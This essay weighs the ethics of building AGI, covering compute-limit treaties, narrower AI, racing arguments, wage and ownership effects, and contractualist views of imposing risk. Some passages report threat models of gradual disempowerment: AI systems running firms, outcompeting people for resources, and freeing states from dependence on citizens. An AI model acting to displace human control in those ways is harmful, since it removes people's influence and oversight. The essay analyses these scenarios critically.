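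The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The agreement would also restrict some research, since better algorithms can make up for a lack of computing power. Inspectors could check compliance because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

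The four researchers admit that this would sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, given that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Whether a 10% risk justifies decades of delay depends on whose lives are counted. At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in 20 years, or 15% of the population. If a successful launch would have saved nearly all of them, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 15 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Even eliminating a 10% risk would not be enough. The proposal therefore makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is likely, as the people who proposed it do, or who gives weight to future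 generations. Anyone else could justify the wait only by a moral objection to gambling with everyone's life.

The other difficulty is getting countries to agree. The four researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that a national slowdown would be too short, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

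Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected it and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. But Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to do so.

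### Using narrower AI instead

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, the generality to do almost any task, and the autonomy to act without supervision. He proposes that developers build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three, which would give up less of AI's benefit than not building it. For example, a program can predict the shapes of proteins better than any biologist, but it can't run a company or copy itself to another computer.

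The case for building narrower AI instead has some support, since systems that fall short of AGI have already helped to design a promising lung drug. 80,000 Hours says that today's models could still transform science and medicine if nobody ever built a stronger one. It is less certain that narrower AI could deliver the largest benefits. If curing ageing requires AI to take over nearly all of biological research, a cure might take many decades with tools that leave the planning to people.

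The boundary would also be hard to enforce, because a general model that answers questions becomes much more autonomous when someone connects it to other software and lets it act in a loop. Bostrom points out that narrow systems can be dangerous too, because a specialised program might help someone make a biological weapon.

Narrower AI can reduce the harm of waiting for AGI, even if it is less capable than AGI. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to live to see AGI even if it came 50 years from now, so they would have time to wait until it was very safe. But he thinks large falls in mortality are unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments need long trials.

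The next table compares the four options for the average person alive today, using the actual death rate. The risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and a successful launch ends nearly all deaths. Narrower AI halves the death rate at once and adds no danger, which is a generous assumption.

| Option | Dies before a launch | Dies in an AI catastrophe | Survives to benefit from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
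| Build now | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Wait ten years | 7.5% | 6.5% | 86% |
| Wait ten years with narrower AI | 3.8% | 6.7% | 89.5% |
| Never build | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On these figures, building now is far better than never building but worse than waiting, so step 4 fails for the fastest project. This result depends on AGI becoming safer with time. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, a person's chance of benefiting would be 80% if AGI were built now, 76% after waiting, and 79% after waiting with the help of narrower AI, so building now would be best.

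Nobody knows how fast safety research will progress, but people who expect it to progress quickly have a reason to wait. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, developers should take that time, and he agrees. People who think more research would hardly help have the most reason to hurry, provided they also think the present risk is acceptable.

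### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Companies can reply that if one of them waited, a rival would build AGI instead. Anthropic defends its work this way in a passage quoted by Lawfare, calling itself a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be among the leaders. Elon Musk has also indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, according to the proposal for an international agreement.

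Even if AGI will be built whatever one careful company does, that may not justify the company taking part, because it can still affect when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is. Suppose the risk from AGI is 20% with the company involved. If the risk would be 21% without it, the company does good by taking part. But if its presence makes rivals hurry, and the risk would be only 19% without it, the company does harm.

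There is some evidence that a developer can lead its competitors to take safety more seriously, and some that competition encourages racing and weaker safety requirements. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz answers in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. In 2025, OpenAI added to its rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

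A company is least responsible for building AGI when another developer would almost certainly build it just as soon and no more carefully. Its responsibility is larger when it is ahead of its rivals or has skills they lack, because its choices then make more difference. A company that makes AGI arrive sooner is responsible for the earlier arrival, even if AGI was inevitable.

Every competitor can use the excuse that leaving the race would barely reduce the risk. Suppose five companies are in a race that creates a 20% risk of extinction. If any one of them left alone, the risk would fall by only half a percentage point, but if all five left and nobody replaced them, the entire risk would disappear. The excuse may work for each company separately, but it doesn't show that the companies together, or the governments that regulate them, have no better option.

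A company that justifies building AGI by saying its rivals would build it anyway should want an enforceable agreement, and should promise to slow down if its rivals do. Amodei partly meets this standard, since he supports mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development, and wants democratic countries to coordinate. But he thinks a complete halt is undesirable and would oppose one even if every rival agreed to it. To justify that position, he needs to argue that AGI's expected benefits are a reason to build it.

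On 30 November 2026 he announced that his own company, Anthropic, would unilaterally delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considers a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

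Lifland and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait in the title would gain about four months, much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

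These estimates seem to support the view that one company's restraint achieves little, but even a small safety benefit could justify a short delay. About 500,000 people, or 0.006% of the world's population, die in three days, so Anthropic's six weeks would be justified if the extra safety work reduced the risk of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it will. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Rivals are unlikely to slow down in return for a delay they can't verify, which is a good reason for the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies.

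Employees face a smaller version of the same problem. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Someone who works on safety might answer that a less careful person would take the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical weapons but can get a job in a laboratory that makes them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it. A utilitarian would probably tell George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation.

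Even by a utilitarian standard, whether an employee should stay at the company depends on the job. A leading researcher who makes models more capable is hard to replace, so leaving could slow the company down, especially if colleagues left too. A safety researcher has a better reason to stay, but only if managers listen. Astra was released even though its testers could not tell whether it was safe. A cautious employee whose warnings change nothing does no more good than a careless replacement would.

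## Who would gain and who would lose

Step 5 of the argument, that an act with the best expected outcome is permissible, can fail because the total benefit can rise while most people lose. AGI could make human labour nearly worthless, enrich a small group of owners and leave governments with little reason to listen to anyone else. But fairness can also favour building AGI, because some of the people who are worst off today, especially the old and the sick, may have the most to gain if it comes soon.

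### Compensation that could happen and compensation that does

Imagine an economy of 10 owners and 90 workers, in which AGI doubles the owners' incomes and cuts wages by a quarter.

| | Before AGI | After AGI, nothing shared | After AGI, owners compensate workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 10 owners | $200,000 | $400,000 | $265,000 |
| Each of 90 workers | $40,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Whole economy | $5.6 million | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |

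AGI makes this economy about 20% richer whether or not the owners share the gains. If they keep everything, 90 out of 100 people are poorer than before, but if each owner hands over $135,000, everyone is richer.

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A looser standard, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. In this case, AGI meets the looser standard even if the owners pay the losers nothing. Amartya Sen objected that the looser standard is unnecessary when the winners do pay compensation and no comfort to the losers when they don't.

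A utilitarian shouldn't rely on it either, because it adds up dollars and not welfare. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness, as Killingsworth's data suggest. Without sharing, the 10 owners gain one doubling each, or 10 in total, while the 90 workers lose about 0.42 of a doubling each, or 37 in total. Welfare falls although income rises. With sharing, welfare goes up by about 19 doublings. So distribution can decide whether AGI has a net benefit at all, before anyone asks whether the result is fair. (The example leaves out health. A cure for cancer could make even the poorer workers better off overall.)

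### How wages could fall

Once AI can do a whole job, an employer won't pay a person much more to do it than the AI would cost.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, even as employers kept introducing new machines. Those machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. AGI would leave much less work of that kind.

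Workers can receive a smaller share of output without being paid less. If output grew tenfold and labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, workers as a group would earn the same as they do now. If the share fell to 3%, their pay would halve. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a scenario in which people stay comfortable but have less and less influence over the economy. In their more extreme scenario, "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy booms.

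Demand for workers may fall early in call centres, because chatbots can already handle many customer questions. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), call centres worldwide employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any previous quarter in records going back to 2009. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT was launched. Since then they have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump is unlikely to be the cause.

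When these workers change jobs, only about 11% move into fields such as technical support or software, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

In the Philippines, by contrast, employment in contact centres and related outsourcing rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to industry association figures in SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI*. The association expects 1.73 million in 2026. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, even thinks AI is fuelling the industry's growth.

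Both sets of figures could be right. The worldwide decline began in rich countries, and some of their work may have moved to Manila. The Philippine total also covers more than call centres. Punongbayan, in *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, adds that the total can grow even while some workers lose their jobs to AI, and that firms might have hired more people without it. Hiring has almost stopped in India, the Philippines' larger rival. Its top IT firms added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025/26 financial year, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat*.

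Workers who keep their jobs don't necessarily share in the gains. Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* reports that Philippine companies now expect call center workers to finish tasks in 170 seconds, when the limit used to be 200. If pay stays the same, the employer or the client gets the whole benefit.

So far the losses are small, with a fall of only 5% even in an occupation this exposed. Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He generally views AI as a normal technology, but makes an exception if AI starts to improve itself.

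O'Sullivan (2025) objects in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance. An estimate of AGI's net benefit should include these harms, even though they are small compared with extinction.

### Who would own the AI

If AI does the work, most of the income goes to whoever owns the AI. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writing for himself and not the company, imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than people can. If human managers only slow such a firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI run it, and rivals must follow or lose business.

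Ball thinks people might live very well on the wealth the machines create, a few people might hold extraordinary wealth and power, or everyone might lose control. In the last case, even shareholders could lose, because owning a company is worth less to them if they can no longer direct it.

Dean Ball rejects the belief that AI will inevitably sideline humans. His main evidence, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), is that people who had known five or ten years ago what AI can do today would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. That is a fair point about the pace of change, but it is less reassuring about AGI, and Ball concedes that he could be wrong if autonomous companies begin to beat human ones.

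In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition as the answer to concentration. Competition between AI companies would keep prices down and make it harder for one of them to take all the profit. It would not protect wages, though, and in Ball's scenario competition drives people out of management.

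### What governments would still need from people

Governments have usually depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people as well as they do partly because of elections and partly because of this dependence. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse.

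AGI could free the state from relying on its citizens' work. The state could tax data centres instead of wages, and use autonomous weapons and automated surveillance instead of soldiers and police. Ball makes much the same argument in *These Parchment Barriers*. Elections might continue, and crime might fall, but a government would have less to lose by ignoring voters.

Some countries already live mainly on income that their citizens don't produce. In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, Woodhouse gives the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has enormous mineral wealth and some of the world's poorest people. Foreign mining companies fund its government, so it has little incentive to invest in education or housing. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it had strong institutions before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to work and to serve in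 the army.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress would continue without interruption, when people losing their jobs and influence might well use the votes they still had to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would spend their growing wealth on changing policy and public opinion, so resistance would become harder the longer people waited. It is unclear which side would prevail, but the reply gives a reason to act early.

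They regard a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's break-even formula leaves this loss out, because it counts a launch as a failure only if people die. Ball goes further, writing that no amount of scientific discovery, technological progress or economic growth would be worth the loss of autonomy he fears. If he is right, step 5 is false as a general rule, because some losses would be too serious for any total benefit to outweigh. A classical utilitarian would disagree and accept a powerless but happy population.

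### Whether anyone has to share

Sharing the gains would be affordable. If output grew tenfold and wages disappeared, a tax of 6% of output would replace everything workers earn today. The difficulty is making somebody pay it.

A company could promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, which is called a windfall clause. The value of such a promise depends on who can enforce it. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns (at 100 times their money for the first investors) and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent. It dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead. A contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to rewrite.

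In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in which every citizen would have a share, along with higher taxes on capital and automatic support if many people lost their jobs, according to ITnews' *OpenAI (ChatGPT) заявила про початок ери суперінтелекту*. These are suggestions to governments and do not oblige OpenAI to contribute anything. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate, but she did not think this was a reason to dismiss the ideas.

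Even payments set by law can be cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a public fund built on oil revenue since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A basic income that depended on each year's budget could be cut in the same way. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* recommends making displaced workers owners of the capital that replaces them. Shares are safer than a yearly payment because their owners have a legal claim to the profits, though only as long as courts protect property.

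*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that organised workers, voters and the threat of violence forced American industry to accept the reforms of the 1930s. If that is right, people should secure their share of AGI's benefits while employers and governments still need them. Woodhouse fears that by the time citizens demanded a basic income, their government would have stopped responding to them.

National schemes would also miss many of the losers. CNA reports that about 70% of the outsourced work in the Philippines comes from North America. It interviewed Paul Ponce, a call centre agent near Manila whose job has paid for his four children's private schooling. If an American company replaced him with AI, a fund for American citizens would pay him nothing, and his own government could not easily tax the profit because most of it would probably arise outside the Philippines.

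### Why fairness might favour speed

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this is a reason to launch AGI sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch.

In his formula, the break-even risk depends on how many years a person has left. If success adds 20 years, someone who would otherwise live another 60 years gets 80, so the break-even risk is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. Someone with 5 years left gets 25, so their break-even risk is 1 − 5/25, or 80%.

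| Years left without AGI | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 96% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 20 | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.6% |

At a 40% risk, the gamble would be good for the older person and bad for the younger one. But if AGI could stop ageing, almost any risk would be worth taking for both of them, at least if they valued every year of life equally.

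Poverty has a similar effect. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and success would add 20 years and give both a life of full quality. If one person's life is now half that good, their break-even risk is 1 − 20/60, or 67%. For the other, whose life is already 90% as good, it is 40%.

Giving priority to the worse off can raise the break-even risk. In a population where half the people have 60 years left and half have 5, the break-even risk for the whole group is 38% if every year counts equally. It rises to 52% if a year counts three times as much when it goes to someone with 5 years left. The weight of three is arbitrary, and prioritarians have no agreed way to choose a weight.

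### The claims of the young

This argument assumes that having few years left makes a person worse off. One could equally say that an 80-year-old is lucky to have had a long life, which a 20-year-old has not yet had the chance to live. A failed launch would give the youngest people the shortest lives.

Bostrom denies that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim, and he finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which are the same for both without the therapy. In rich countries, that comparison still tends to favour older people, because today's children will probably live to an older age than people who are now about 80.

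Both patients in the example would die far short of a normal lifespan, so it does not settle whether people have a special claim to reach one. Bostrom discusses a version of the view that they do, which he calls the "full cup". It holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. He agrees that, on this view, humanity should wait significantly longer, because the old have little to gain from AGI and the young have a great deal to lose.

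He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. An 80-year-old restored to youthful health would have as much to live for as anyone. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

These are good reasons to think long lives are worth having, but they are weaker against the related "fair innings" view, which is about fairness. Even if an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old would enjoy 20 more years equally, the older person has already had 60 years that the younger one might never get.

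But the fair innings view doesn't always favour delay. Suppose, using invented death rates, that a quarter of the 20-year-olds in a rich country would die before 70 without AGI, and half of those in a poor country would. If a successful launch would save them all, it would improve a young person's chance of reaching 70 as long as its risk were below 25% in the rich country or 50% in the poor one. So young people in poor countries could also have a claim to a faster launch on grounds of fairness.

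### Whether the poor would receive the benefits

Bostrom's prioritarian argument is about when AGI arrives. He leaves aside most questions about who would benefit, although he notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others. This omission matters a great deal for the poor. Effective drug combinations against HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but years later most Africans who needed them still had no access.

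A poor person might have 35 years left and a rich person 45. If success gave each of them 20 more years, their break-even risks would be 36% and 31%, so the poor person would have more reason to favour an early launch. But if the poor person had only a one-in-four chance of getting the treatment, the expected gain would be 5 years and the break-even risk would fall to 13%. Similarly, a very old person with 5 years left would gain nothing from a cure that arrived 10 years after the launch.

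Lost wages could reverse the result. If the poor person also lost their job to AGI and their life became a fifth worse, the 40 years they could expect after a successful launch would be worth 32 of their present years. That is less than the 35 they would have had without AGI, so the launch would leave them worse off even if it carried no risk of extinction.

The poor can be helped without taking the risk of building artificial general intelligence. Many of the diseases that shorten their lives already have cheap treatments, and rich countries could pay for more of them now. Anyone who wants to build AGI quickly for the sake of the poor should therefore support that spending too, and should want companies and governments to be legally bound, before any launch, to provide the treatments and replace the lost income.

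## Whether benefits to many can justify risking each person's life

Even if everyone shared fairly in AGI's benefits, its builders would have put each person's life at risk for the sake of a larger total benefit. Many philosophers doubt that a total benefit can justify what anyone does to an individual. If they are right, step 5 is false as a general rule. Most of them were not writing about AI, so their arguments need some adapting.

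### The separateness of persons

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, for example by having a bad tooth pulled. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarianism applies this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person, so one person's loss can be justified by another's gain. But the dental patient receives the benefit of her own pain, while a person who loses for someone else's sake gets nothing. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there are only separate people with separate lives, and no social being with a good of its own, so sacrificing one person for the rest just uses that person.

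C. S. Lewis, quoted in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018), made a similar point about pain. If two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody feels twice the pain.

Utilitarians reply that they never supposed otherwise. They add up welfare because each person's welfare matters, and they see no other way to give everyone equal weight. This answers the charge of confusion, but the only justification it gives a person who loses out is that others gained more.

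*Risk Ethics* notes that utilitarianism makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for some advantage and exposing someone else to the same risk for the same advantage. On this theory, a developer who would gladly risk his own life to build AGI needs no further argument for risking a stranger's life on the same terms.

### The transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tries to explain right and wrong without adding up benefits and harms across people. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People may object only on their own behalf, and in the original version we compare their objections one at a time.

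Scanlon's best-known example is an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on a technician, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. If the station waits an hour for the match to end, his injury will not get worse, but he will be in agony until then. On a utilitarian view, the disappointment of enough viewers would outweigh his agony. Scanlon argues that the station must stop the broadcast however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what the technician is suffering.

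The same method gives a worse answer when the claims are equal. If the tide is about to drown one swimmer on a rock and five on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock, all six have the same objection to being left behind. Comparing their objections one at a time therefore seems to give no reason to save the five rather than the one.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says his earlier treatment of such cases was mistaken. The lone swimmer has to take account of the reasons of all five others, and a person's reasons can add up. A father has more reason to go home early if both his wife and his daughter want him there than if only one does. The lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, which leaves the other four claims unopposed. She therefore can't reasonably object if the lifeguard saves the five. Scanlon admits he has no general account of how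 such reasons add up.

Claims of unequal size are harder. In an example of Parfit's, a woman called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 unless we help. We can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, including her, live to 35. Blue has far more at stake than any other single person, so the original version of contractualism favours her. Parfit thought this verdict was clearly wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism. If he was right, anyone who objects to adding up AGI's benefits should object to adding up small gains, like the viewers' enjoyment, but not years of life.

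### Which risks people may impose

The technician is certain to suffer, whereas AGI only might kill people. Most harmful acts also carry only a risk of harm. Fried (2015) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that even someone who aims a gun at your head and pulls the trigger might have forgotten to load it.

Rights may not offer simple protection against such acts, because if even a small risk of killing someone violates their right not to be killed, nobody may drive a car. Nozick asked how small a probability of harm must be before imposing it violates no one's rights. According to McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, Nozick found it difficult to see how a theory of natural rights could solve the problem.

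If people had rights only against large risks, any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and small risks would still accumulate. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1 in 100, which most people would consider very large if a stranger imposed it all at once. So the size of the risk can't be the only thing that makes driving acceptable.

Nozick considered allowing risky acts as long as whoever causes harm pays compensation. He thought this would not be enough, because some acts would frighten people even if they knew they would be compensated for any harm, and people who were afraid but unharmed would get nothing. Society could therefore forbid such acts, but it would then have to compensate people whom the ban disadvantages, such as a man with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive and has to take taxis.

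Compensation cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. It is more promising for the routine risks that *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers. Nozick's point about fear applies to AGI, because people who know that a launch has a 10% chance of killing them and their families will live with that fear even if the launch succeeds. Under his rule about bans, AI companies would be owed little compensation because, unlike the man with epilepsy, they would not be losing an ordinary activity that everyone else may still do.

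The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson instead starts from the presumption that each of us has a right not to be put at risk by others. He argues that this right can be overridden only if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this test, since drivers endanger one another but each may be better off than if nobody drove.

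AGI looks much less like an exchange of risks, because a few thousand people would impose the risk on eight billion, most of whom never put the developers in comparable danger. Building it could still pass Hansson's test if the cures reached everyone, but would fail if everyone shared the danger while a small group kept most of the wealth and power, even if the total benefit was enormous.

### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

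A contractualist also has to decide whether a risky act must be justifiable to each person given their prospects beforehand (the ex ante view) or given how they end up (the ex post view). Suppose a man benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. A rule that allowed driving was good for him beforehand, but given how he ended up, his objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to a ban. In a large city someone is almost certain to end up like him, so the ex post view seems to forbid driving.

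Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with a choice between three vaccines against a virus that will kill a million children if nobody acts.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg permanently paralysed |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 whose names we know are certain to die |

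Vaccines 2 and 3 can both be expected to leave 1,000 children dead, but Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first and Vaccine 3 last. With Vaccine 3, the children who are certain to die can object that we let them die to spare other children a paralysed leg, whereas no child has such an objection to Vaccine 2 in advance. An ex post contractualist would prefer Vaccine 1 to both, because Vaccine 2 is almost certain to leave some child dead, and death is worse than a paralysed leg.

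Frick argues mainly by imagining the choice for a single child. Rüger illustrates this by scoring a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to the child and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99, so a guardian who cared only about that child would choose Vaccine 2. The same reasoning applies to each of the million children. Whatever happens, we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew, and this justification doesn't depend on adding together harms to different children.

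Rüger finds this argument "very seductive" but thinks it brings aggregation back in. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box or at the other 25, and if you refuse, he will kill everyone. Shooting at the ordinary box will kill the person inside. The heavy glass will stop the bullets but splinter, leaving the 25 hostages slightly disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. A contractualist who can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box has to save her.

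If the boxes are instead opaque, nobody knows who is in which, and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view we may let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger cannot see why opaque boxes should make this permissible. The answer also depends on the number of hostages, as it would for a utilitarian. Twenty-five losses of half a point add up to more than the ten points lost when someone dies. With only 19 people in the heavy boxes, they would add up to less, and on the ex ante view the person in the ordinary box would be spared.

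In another of Frick's cases, the ex ante view ignores the number of lives at stake when it seems to matter. A mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 others from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but the trapped miner has the strongest individual claim, so Frick would rescue him. If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that the company should let the trapped miner die if enough lives are at stake, and that contractualism needs other principles to explain why. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist could appeal to the same principles.

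Common opinion seems to draw on both views. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a city lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people accept that policy but think an ambulance driver must brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if five patients would die as a result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists, including Scanlon, who defended the ex post view in 1998, now prefer the ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

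### If the gamble is good for each person

Frick's argument suggests the best reply to the charge that AGI's defenders sacrifice individuals for a greater total benefit. If building AGI improves every living person's own prospects, the builders can give each of us the same justification the doctors give each family, without adding up benefits across people. Bostrom's comparison with a heart operation is appealing for a similar reason, although his break-even formula describes the average person rather than each individual.

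The ex post view would not necessarily forbid the gamble either. If AGI offered only wealth, its defenders would be in the same position as the football fans, because nobody's extra income is comparable to another person's death. But if AGI also offered cures, a person who died of cancer because nobody launched it would have a very strong objection to not launching, just as a person killed by a failed launch would have a very strong objection to launching.

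However, the ex ante reply works only if the gamble is good for *each* person, not just on average. The risk must therefore be below everyone's break-even risk. In the earlier example, the young person has 60 years left and the old person has 5, and each would gain 20 more from a successful launch.

| Risk of extinction | Young person's change in expected years | Old person's change in expected years | Who has the stronger objection |
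|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4 | +15 | The old person, to not launching |
| 35% | −8 | +11 | The old person, to not launching |
| 50% | −20 | +7.5 | The young person, to launching |

At a 20% risk the reply succeeds, since both people gain. At 35% it fails, because the launch is bad for the young person. But the launch is still permissible, because contractualism doesn't give everyone a veto. It compares the two claims one to one, and the old person stands to lose more from not launching than the young person does from launching. This holds even if the young outnumber the old by nine to one, when the total of expected years would go down. At 50% the young person's claim is stronger, so the launch is impermissible even if nine people in ten are old and the total goes up. Contractualism can therefore be either more permissive or stricter than utilitarianism.

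People's incomes also affect whether the gamble is good for them. Jones notes that poor people should be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards, and rich or very cautious people less willing. In his first model, with γ at 2 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the AI is worth using only if a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. A year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American but 13 to one who consumes twice as much, so the same AI worsens the richer person's prospects. The model doesn't work for the very poor, since it implies that anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead, which is plainly false.

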